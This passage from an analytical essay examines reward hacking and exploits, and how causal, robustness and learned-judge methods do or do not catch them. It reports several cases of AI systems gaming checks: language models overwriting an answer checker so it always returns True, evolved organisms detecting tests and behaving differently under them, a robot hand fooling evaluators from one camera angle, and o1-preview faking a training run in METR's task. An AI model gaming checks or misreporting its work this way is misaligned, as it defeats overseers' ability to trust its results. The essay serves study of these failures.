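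Designers could add settings that break the bug, such as a track where targets never reappear, but all three methods assume that they don't. Zhang and colleagues require that settings differ only in variables outside the reward's ancestors. If a setting changes an ancestor, their method still finds the right causal variables, but the resulting representation no longer serves as a single model of all the settings. Sonar and colleagues require that the best actions be the same in every setting, but patching track A changes the best action from looping to racing. Arjovsky and colleagues require that the average target, given its direct causes, be the same in every setting. A patch to the reward function that paid for each target only once would violate this condition, since the same number of hits would no longer bring the same score. Designers who break the bug on purpose may learn a great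 deal, but they must first suspect that it exists and decide that it is a bug. In deciding this, they supply information about what they want that the method cannot find by itself.

Including the designers' intentions in the causal graph takes more than adding a variable for finishing the race. The boat's movements influence whether it finishes, but if finishing has no effect on the score, finishing is not an ancestor of the reward. If finishing earned a 50-point bonus, it would be an ancestor, and the method would keep it along with the hits.

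The designers' intentions themselves have a better claim to a place in the graph, because they influenced how the designers wrote the reward function. In that wide sense, they are a cause of every point the boat earns. But these methods learn about causes from variation, and the intentions stay the same throughout training. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which an irrelevant variable happens to have the same value in every training setting. Keeping it does no harm there, so the data can't show that it should be removed. Similarly, leaving out a relevant cause that never varies does no harm in training, so the data can't show that it should be included. An agent trained on many reward functions, written by designers with different aims, might learn how aims shape rewards. But someone would have to record those aims, which again means measuring what people want.

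### Causal knowledge that serves any goal

Perhaps an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes would have to understand its environment so well that it stopped exploiting the environment. The first part of this idea, that coping with such changes requires understanding, has strong support. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a *utility*, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the world. They then change the world by intervening on its variables, tell the agent what has changed, and ask how well it decides without further training. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the best possible expected utility and the expected utility of its own decision.

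They proved that, in almost all such problems, the best decisions under every change of this kind contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of the utility's ancestors, including causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. If the agent has a small regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To judge the patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

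The proof relies on the point at which the best decision switches. A worked example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, a short paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), shows how. An agent guesses whether a hidden variable *Y* is 0 or 1 and earns a point if it is right. (The paper describes the utility as a logical AND, but its arithmetic rewards a match.) When another variable *X* is 0, the best guess is 0. Now suppose that, with probability *q*, someone sets *X* to 0 and leaves *Y* alone, and that otherwise they force *Y* to be 1. The agent should guess 0 when *q* is high and 1 when it is low. If its guess switches at *q* = 5/7, both guesses must be equally good there, so

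5/7 · *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X* = 0) = 1/2,

which gives a probability of 0.7. An observer can thus learn how *X* affects *Y* just by watching when the agent changes its mind.

The second half of the idea does not follow. Richens and Everitt also proved that a causal model of the environment is enough to find the best decisions for *any* utility function defined on its variables. An agent with an accurate causal model of the boat race would be able to work out both how to finish the course quickly and how to collect the most points in the lagoon. Its objective would determine which it does. I infer this from the theorem, since Richens and Everitt do not test agents that exploit their rewards.

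Richens and Everitt's main theorems cover only decisions that do not influence the rest of the world, such as a diagnosis, which does not change the patient's disease. They therefore do not directly apply to a boat race, where steering changes the boat's position. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this restriction. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a corresponding result for agents whose actions affect their environment, and shows how it applies to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

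Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They keep the environment fixed and vary the goals, which are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose that, for every such goal, an agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then one can work out the environment's dynamics from the agent's choices alone. If *P* is the true probability of moving from one state to another after some action, the error in the estimate is at most

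√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet this condition. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered longer goals. The 2026 paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the result and proves that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

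The bound suggests which bugs a capable agent must know about. An agent with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. For a transition that happens half the time, its error is at most 0.14. For a glitch with a probability of 1 percent, the error is at most 0.028, nearly three times the probability itself, so the agent might behave as if the glitch did not exist. But the bound is zero when *P* is 1, as it would be for a target that always reappears after a fixed delay in a version of the boat race without a time limit. The agent's policy would have to reflect a completely reliable glitch like this.

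Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out another limit. All these proofs treat the agent as a function that receives a description of its task or setting, and they recover the model by changing that description. An agent that sees only its own trajectory would have to carry the information in its memory.

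Richens and colleagues conclude from the two sets of results that coping with changed settings requires strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals in a fixed setting. Training an agent to be robust may therefore teach it more about the causes of its reward, including bugs. Richens and Everitt define robustness in terms of regret, which they measure by the agent's existing utility, and they leave out changes to that utility. If the score is the utility, a boat that races properly has a regret of 22 points on track A, 16 on track B and 25 on track C, so a robust boat is one that finds the loop on every track that has one.

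## What a changed environment can show

The comparison holds if it is about what happens when conditions change rather than what the agent relies on. The cow classifier fails on a beach, and the looping boat fails once the targets stop reappearing. Let *M* be the environment in which an agent trained and *M*′ the same environment after someone patches a bug, or the real world if *M* was a simulator. A policy is then an exploit if it earns a high proxy reward in *M* and a low one in *M*′. This definition doesn't refer to spurious features or intentions. It also covers a bug that yields reward on every training track, because *M*′ doesn't have to be one of the training settings.

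Researchers already change environments to detect reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained language models on tasks with deliberate loopholes and counted a response as hacking if it earned the proxy reward with the loophole present but failed with the loophole removed. One loophole was a hint in the prompt of a maths problem. A small model learned to copy the hint and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. Another loophole was in the program that scored the answers, so the researchers scored the same answers again with a program that lacked the loophole.

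### New observations and new rules

Replacing the hint changes what the model sees but not the problem or its correct answer, so a model that had worked out the answer would still pass. This matches the test of the cow classifier, where putting the cow on a beach doesn't change the correct label. Replacing the scoring program, by contrast, changes the rules under which an answer earns reward.

A failure shows different things depending on which part of the environment changed. If only the observations change, every sequence of actions still leads to the same states and earns the same reward, so an agent that does worse must have depended on something it saw. If the dynamics or the reward function change, the same actions have different results, and an agent can fail without having misread anything. For example, if a patch stops the targets in the lagoon from coming back, the looping boat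 is still following the policy that was best before the patch.

Changing the observations can show that an exploit depends on an input, but that input need not be spurious. The models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained with a prompt that described a loophole. They could overwrite the function that checked their answers so that it always returned "True", and they did so almost every time. When the researchers deleted the description at test time, two models almost entirely stopped. The behaviour clearly depended on the description, but the description was true, whereas grass in a photo doesn't make the animal in it a cow.

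### Surfing on boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The hiders earned a point while all of them were out of sight and lost one while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they got no reward for doing so. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each game.

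After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further developments, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a seeker that held on to the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

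The hiders also found a bug. Dharna and colleagues recount that a hider could push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In its post about the project, OpenAI wrote that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in ways nobody intended.

Box surfing appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the environment most, changing the number of agents and boxes, the shapes of the boxes, the starting positions and the walls from game to game. When they took out the walls but kept the rest of the variation, the agents learned to lock the ramps away but not to surf. With less variation still, the agents never learned to use ramps. These results compare training runs rather than test one trained policy in new places, but variety seems to have helped the agents discover the exploit.

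Changing the physics or removing the ramps would end box surfing. But removing the ramps would also stop the seekers from jumping into shelters directly from a ramp, a skill that Baker and colleagues present as a success.

### Fireballs that never arrive

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs by an agent that acted at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die, so it could stand in for the game. A small controller then trained entirely inside this imitation. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to a limit of 2,100.

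In the first experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from shooting at all during some runs. If a fireball began to form, the controller could put it out by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The controller received the second network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing the memory of the game engine. This input made it easier for the controller to find movements that exploited the network's errors.

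Ha and Schmidhuber could make the learned world more random by raising a setting called temperature. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures, then ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the learned world | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
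| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions, no training | – | 210 |

The real game gives the controller the same kind of input as the learned world, so mainly the rules change. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in training, although individual runs varied widely. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made the network's errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

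The top-row controller's collapse in the real game may show only that it had learned nothing useful, not that an exploit failed outside the simulator. At 0.10, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge fireballs.

### A radio in place of an oscillator

Some exploits arise without a simulator. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. An evolutionary algorithm tested real circuits made of ten transistors and a grid of programmable switches, then kept and varied those with the highest scores. The score played the same part as a proxy reward, although no agent was acting step by step.

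Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but these circuits had none. Transistors rarely start oscillating by chance, so Layzell also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have been amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The circuit board's metal tracks acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to score well.

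Switching off those computers would presumably have silenced the radio, so the repaired definition would call the radio an exploit. But some of the real oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by up to 30 percent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar case, in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that perfectly distinguished a high-frequency signal from a low one. The circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and exploited quirks of one chip.

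These circuits did what their designers wanted in the only place they were required to work, but the radio did not. Unplugging equipment cannot distinguish the two cases. Layzell's team could do so because an oscilloscope showed whether the output was the intended steady wave.

### From simulated robots to real ones

Roboticists often train policies in simulation and then run them on real robots, so they have long experience with changed environments. They call the difference in performance the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, warns that a policy can do well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. For example, simulated navigation policies may take shortcuts through space that a real robot cannot enter, according to *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026).

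In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot whose controller had only two adjustable numbers, and scored each gait by the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best simulated gait covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in the simulator and 411 on the real robot. They then mapped the possible gaits with 5,500 trials in the simulator and another 5,500 on the robot. The simulator had four separate regions of good gaits, while the robot seemed to have only one, which overlapped the simulator's in one small area.

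One remedy, the transferability approach, relies on the simulator only where it is accurate. It occasionally runs a simulated gait on the real robot and compares the two paths. About ten comparisons are enough to fit a function that predicts how closely simulation and reality will agree for other gaits. Evolution then favours gaits that score well on both simulated distance and predicted agreement. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and went further on the real robot than gaits from any other method tried. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports a gait found this way that covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality.

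However, the method missed the best real gaits, which covered about 1,500 millimetres. Mouret and colleagues suggest that such gaits are probably finely tuned, and a simulator reproduces finely tuned movements badly. Requiring a gait to work equally well in simulation and in reality therefore excludes some gaits that the designers want.

Current robot policies also fail for reasons mostly unrelated to exploits. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy tested did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation than on a real robot arm. In paired attempts, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only in reality. The policy GR00T N1.7 put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place, which largely explains the low success rates on such tasks. In simulation,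 the policy was putting objects in bins as intended, but clumsy movements were less likely to make it fail.

A policy can also do better in reality than in simulation. In *SimFoundry* (2026), the policy π₀ successfully stacked dishes in 100 percent of real attempts but only 34 percent of simulated ones. Simulated success is therefore not an upper limit on real success for every simulator, although *SO-101 Bench* advises treating it as one.

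### Which changes count

These cases fill all four combinations of exploit or legitimate strategy with failure or survival.

| | Fails after the change | Survives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Stopping fireballs from forming, when the agent moves to the real game | Box surfing, when the layout changes; killing monsters on the early levels of NetHack, when the game generates a new dungeon |
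| Legitimate strategy | An evolved oscillator, when someone unplugs a soldering iron; putting an object in a bin, when the bin is lighter | Dodging fireballs after training at temperature 1.15, when the agent moves to the real game; a walking gait, when it moves to a real robot |

Box surfing survives a new layout but would fail under different physics, so an advocate of the repaired definition could object that a new layout is the wrong change to make. But some change will make almost any strategy fail. In the toy race without a finishing bonus, for example, a fallen tree could block the course just after the second target.

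| Change to the race | Points for looping | Points for following the course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 8 |
| Targets stop reappearing | 3 | 8 |
| A tree blocks the course | 30 | 2 |

If the tree is a fair test, then racing is the exploit. We would call the first change a patch and the second an obstacle because we want the boat to race. The size of the change can't settle this either. Box surfing survived when Baker and colleagues rearranged the whole play area, but one small change to how agents propel themselves would end it.

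Intentions matter in the cow test too, since people decided the label should depend on the animal, not the landscape. But the classifier's training labels already reflected that decision, whereas the designers' preference for racing is reflected only in their choice of *M*′.

Experts can disagree about whether a behavior is an exploit even when they agree about every physical fact. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for fast gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, including gaits in which its feet never touched the ground. The researchers thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues list this among "legitimate solutions", while Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, call it an exploit. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of emerging strategy, but they also list it among the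 "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should prevent. Testing the agents in a changed environment would not resolve either case.

Patches also cover only bugs that someone has noticed. In another case Lehman and colleagues recount, an evolutionary algorithm searched a physicists' model for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to prevent this. The algorithm then found arrangements that broke a different law of physics, and these passed in the patched model just as a real discovery would have.

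### Naming the conditions of use

Designers might avoid this problem by naming, before training, the conditions in which they plan to use the agent. Any strategy that did well in training but failed under those conditions would count as an exploit. This would prevent anyone from choosing a patch to fit a verdict they had already reached.

This works well when a simulator stands in for something else and success is easy to measure there. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted an agent that survives in the real game, so they did not need to know how the learned fireballs went wrong. Programming tasks are similar when a full set of tests is available. In training, a program could earn full reward by passing either the full tests or a weaker check with a loophole, but *SimHack* (2026) counted it as correct only if it passed all the full tests and did not exploit the loophole. Those tests specified much of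 the desired behavior before training began.

Changing the test environment does not help when the bug is also present where the agent will be used. If people want the boat to play CoastRunners, they will use it in a game with a lagoon. The evolved radio would keep its good score as long as it stayed in the same laboratory with the same computers running.

Success can also be wrongly defined where a system is used. *Physical AI* (2026) separates a *dynamics gap*, in which simulated objects move differently from real ones, from an *objective gap*, in which simulated success is not real success. In an objective gap, for example, a program might count a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. If the designers also measured only depth on the real robot, the bad insertion would still count as a success. *Physical AI* recommends redefining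 success and reward in such cases, which means going back to the intended outcome.

Naming the conditions also doesn't separate exploits from ordinary failures. A policy that knocks over a light bin fails in use, but it didn't exploit the reward in the simulator. To tell the two apart, designers also have to say what counts as success in the training environment. They can then compare proxy reward with intended value without changing the environment.

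### What the tests are good for

Changing an environment can show whether a strategy depends on a particular mechanism. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them. He suspected that the oscilloscope was giving them an electrical path to ground. He confirmed this when he simulated such a circuit with a simple resistance in place of the oscilloscope and it worked.

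Researchers can also add loopholes on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds them to text games, for example as a hidden file of solutions, so that a program can automatically flag any agent that opens the file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the idea to command-line tasks. Such tests reliably show that an agent used a loophole, but not always why. An agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak one may trigger a bug by accident. The method also covers only loopholes that the designers chose in advance, and it assumes that the original environment has no other bugs.

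Tests under changed conditions can also predict failure in use, whether or not an exploit is the cause. Even an inaccurate simulator may help designers choose between policies. In *SimFoundry*, three policies put away a marker in 60, 48 and 32 percent of real attempts, and in 20, 4 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The simulated success rates were far too low, but they ranked the policies correctly. *Physical AI* recommends two checks to find the cause of a gap between simulated and real results. Replaying the same commands in simulation and on the robot can expose faulty dynamics, and comparing recorded successes with physical outcomes can expose a faulty measure of success.

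Predictions of this kind assume that behaviour in the test resembles behaviour in use. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating there, while replicating faster elsewhere. When Ofria made the test inputs match the ordinary ones, the organisms evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking replication in the ordinary environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors there.

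## Learned judges and visible cues, where the comparison holds

In the boat race, a program counted hits and awarded points. Language models, and increasingly robots, often train on scores from a learned judge instead. Such a judge is a classifier that takes the agent's outputs as its inputs, so the objection that a reward function also has an input fully applies here.

### How a judge learns

A typical judge is a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt *x* and an answer *y* into a single score, *r*(*x*, *y*). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training fits the scores to their choices. Yang and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

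*P*(*y*₁ ≻ *y*₂ | *x*) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)].

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.

The four premises fit this kind of learning well. The judge's input includes length, layout and tone. The label is right whenever people chose the better answer. Researchers usually collect the comparisons before they train the judge, so the judge's scores don't affect the comparisons. Length doesn't determine whether a solution to a maths problem is correct, and the link between length and correctness varies between datasets. If longer answers happened to be better in the comparisons, length is a spurious feature in the strict sense.

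Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found shortcuts even in judges trained on perfect labels. They trained networks on an expert's play to predict the true reward in simple games. In the Atari game Seaquest, they blurred one part of the screen at a time and found that the predictions depended most consistently on the score display. The network only had to detect that the digits had changed. In Breakout, where the display updates one step too late to help, the predictions depended mostly on the ball.

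### From the judge's shortcut to the policy's exploit

A policy can exploit a shortcut in a learned judge only if the environment allows it. Michaud and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent earns a reward for moving onto a goal block, which covers the block. The judge learned to give a high score whenever no goal block was visible, so it gave nearly full marks to a world with no goal. In a new world with two goals, its scores were badly wrong, at about zero when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise. But reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one, and a policy trained on these scores did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. If the world also contained an object that deleted every goal block, training on the same judge's scores would lead the agent to that object.

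In a robot experiment, the policy did exploit its judge. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a judge that scores camera images against a written instruction. On the untrained policy's attempts, a success outscored an attempt that opened the upper drawer only 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure hid this weakness, since a random success outscored a random failure 85 percent of the time. Only about a sixth of the failures involved the wrong drawer. In the rest, the arm usually made little progress, which made them easy for the judge to tell from successes.

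Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm. The wrong-drawer rate there was 8.3 percent before either kind of training, 24.2 percent after training on Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on the completion record.

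They explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training also penalises departures from the starting policy π₀:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp[*r*(*y*)/β],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 17 percent of attempts succeed, 14 percent open the wrong drawer and 69 percent fail in other ways, with scores of 1, 0.9 and 0. If β is such that each extra point doubles an outcome's weight, the shares become 26, 20 and 53 percent. Both kinds of drawer-opening gain at the expense of the obvious failures. If the judge had given the wrong drawer a score of 0, the shares would be 29, 12 and 59 percent.

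In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone. Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to correctly predict in which of three layouts the arm would do worse after training. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 percent in that layout and did not rise in the other two.

The designers hid the misleading feature from the judge. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction kept in its starting place, so the judge never saw the upper drawer move. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, and the real arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. Masking works here because the designers applied it only to the judge's input, so the policy still saw both drawers.

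### The hand in front of the camera

The judge can also be a person. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method where a person repeatedly watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and shows the person more pairs, selecting those whose ranking is most uncertain. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

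In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues stress that the evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint. In a flat picture, a hand that overlaps an object is usually touching it. The evaluators used this cue as a shortcut, and the robot's behaviour made it unreliable.

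The learned reward function, by contrast, could have predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly and still rewarded the trick, because the choices were wrong. The health-care program that predicted costs had the same problem. More comparisons from the same camera would have repeated the error. OpenAI instead improved the evaluators' input, where the mistake began, by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

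### Judges trained on cause and effect

Recent methods for repairing judges borrow directly from work on shortcuts in classifiers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) divide an answer's attributes into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. They assume that the relation between the causal attributes and true quality would stay the same if the labellers or writers changed, but that correlations with the spurious attributes might change.

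The Crome method adds two kinds of comparison to the training data. For the first, a language model lists the attributes that matter for a question and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them, changing as little else as possible. The judge learns to score the better version higher. For the second, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. Training then penalises the judge if it still scores the longer or neater one higher. Nobody has to list the spurious attributes in advance. Crome then keeps the new pairs that an ordinary judge gets wrong or ranks with low confidence.

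Crome raised one 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers, from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. A rival method that also adds training pairs reached 82.5 percent. Crome's largest gains over that method were in safety and reasoning, but it did worse on ordinary chat in several comparisons. It was also still sensitive to superficial changes in the test inputs. Its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent when they contained paraphrases, odd punctuation or irrelevant text, compared with 21.5 percent for the rival.

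CausalRM, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits the judge's internal representation of an answer into two parts and lets the score depend only on the first. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is adjusted to make that scorer fail. Another network must be able to rebuild the original representation from both parts, which keeps the method from discarding information. The aim is for length and style to end up in the part that can't affect the score.

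To test this, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut in the training data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 percent of the preferred answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. If the insertions were independent, then in pairs where only one answer had the phrase, it marked the preferred answer about 94 percent of the time. In the test data, the phrase appeared equally often in preferred and rejected answers. The table shows accuracy on comparisons from the same source as the training data.

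| Judge | Accuracy after training with the planted phrase (%) | Change from training on clean data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2 | −11.4 |
| GoalRM | 62.2 | −8.9 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 |

Yang and colleagues tested resistance to a polite stock opening that accompanies good answers in training, a setup very close to the coloured digits. They call this a test of sycophancy, but the opening contains no praise. They also measured the effect of length on maths problems. CausalRM's average score hardly changed with length, while the other judges clearly favoured shorter solutions, so a "length bias" can favour short answers.

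A third approach rewards relevance. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from the answer, and use its error as a sign that the answer has drifted from what the user asked. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. But the relation between relevance and quality, too, changes from one kind of prompt to another. A refusal to help with a dangerous request looks off-topic by this measure, while a harmful answer looks relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with people's choices.

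### Answers that nobody compared

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Yang and colleagues trained policies to solve maths problems, using each type of judge in turn as the reward. The starting model got 66.9 percent right. Training on CausalRM raised this to 74.0 percent, and training on a standard judge to 67.8, but training on InfoRM lowered it to 48.0. InfoRM is itself a fix, designed to filter out information irrelevant to human preference, and a version trained on dialogue had lost only 4.0 points to the planted phrase. On maths, it picked the better of two answers 66.1 percent of the time, close to the standard judge's 67.9. It could not have been predicted from either result that a policy would find wrong answers that InfoRM scored highly.

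*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* calls this a reward-model generalization gap, meaning that the judge predicts preferences less well on the optimised policy's answers than on the answers in the judge's training data. Its errors on the new answers may come from a shortcut or just from too little training data on similar answers. In both cases, training pushes the policy toward whichever errors raise its score.

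Retraining the judge as the policy changes is an obvious response. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* does this by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the current policy writes, and reports better results on summaries and chat. But reweighting can't help with a kind of answer that appears in none of the old comparisons. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's internal state into the judge and update the judge at every round. That raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percent without new human labels. However, the updates treat the answer that the judge already scores highest as the winner, so they reinforce the judge's mistake if that answer is an exploit.

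Wang and colleagues report that quality also declines under heavy optimisation when the policy is trained directly on human comparisons, without a separate judge, and when a system picks the highest-scoring of many answers.

### Gaming and improvement

People respond to judges too, and the field of strategic classification studies what happens when they do. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who learn of this will contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better programmers. But if skilled people merely tend to contribute, applicants can raise their scores without becoming more skilled.

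In the formal version, a person with features *x* faces a scoring rule *f* and chooses the change *a* that maximises *f*(*x* + *a*) − *c*(*a*; *x*), the new score minus the cost of changing. Let *Y* be the quality that the company cares about. The improvement that the rule brings about is

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond] − E[*Y*].

If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues say that it encourages gaming.

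This definition covers the boat as well as the flattering chatbot. Hitting the same target again raises the boat's score without any progress, just as adding praise to an answer raises its score without making it more accurate. Neither the boat nor the applicant has to misread anything. An invariance method with the score as its target looks for causes of the score, whereas Miller and colleagues look for causes of *Y*, which someone has to name. They prove that any procedure for reliably designing scoring rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out the causal relations between the features and *Y*.

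A judge can rely entirely on a feature that does not cause quality and still encourage improvement, as an example from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose that practice increases skill and skill improves a portfolio, but a better portfolio does not make anyone more skilled. The company scores only the portfolio. If practice makes portfolio work easier, the easiest way to raise the score can include practice. Under one measure of effort that fits their formula, an applicant adds 1 unit to the portfolio and 0.5 to practice, and skill rises by 0.5. Whether a judge's shortcut does harm therefore depends on what is easy for those it judges. The grid-world judge, similarly, was harmless until someone added an object that could delete the goals.

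### The agent that ran past the coin

Sometimes the policy itself relies on a misleading cue. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun and gave it 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. After they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it kept running to the right-hand end of the level.

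The reward was correct in both training and testing, and it fell when the agent missed the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization and compare it to a supervised model's use of unreliable features. A looping boat, by contrast, keeps earning more reward than a boat that races.

CoinRun also satisfies the premise about data because, although the agent produced its own runs, the level generator placed the coins, and no policy could change how often a coin was at the end of a level. The designers could therefore weaken the correlation. A wide variety of layouts in the training levels had not been enough, but placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels helped a great deal.

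In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training had distinguished colour from shape, so this counts as a mistake only if the designers meant it to seek lines.

The comparison is less apt when the misleading object is also useful. In a maze game, an agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed one key for each. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Hiding the keys would have made the task impossible. Training with different ratios of keys to chests might have taught the agent when to stop collecting.

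### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Language model researchers often use "reward hacking" in another sense. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. The boat engaged in misspecified-reward exploitation, which one can diagnose only by knowing how the model was trained. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. For example, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy an existing model and add random noise to simulate training.

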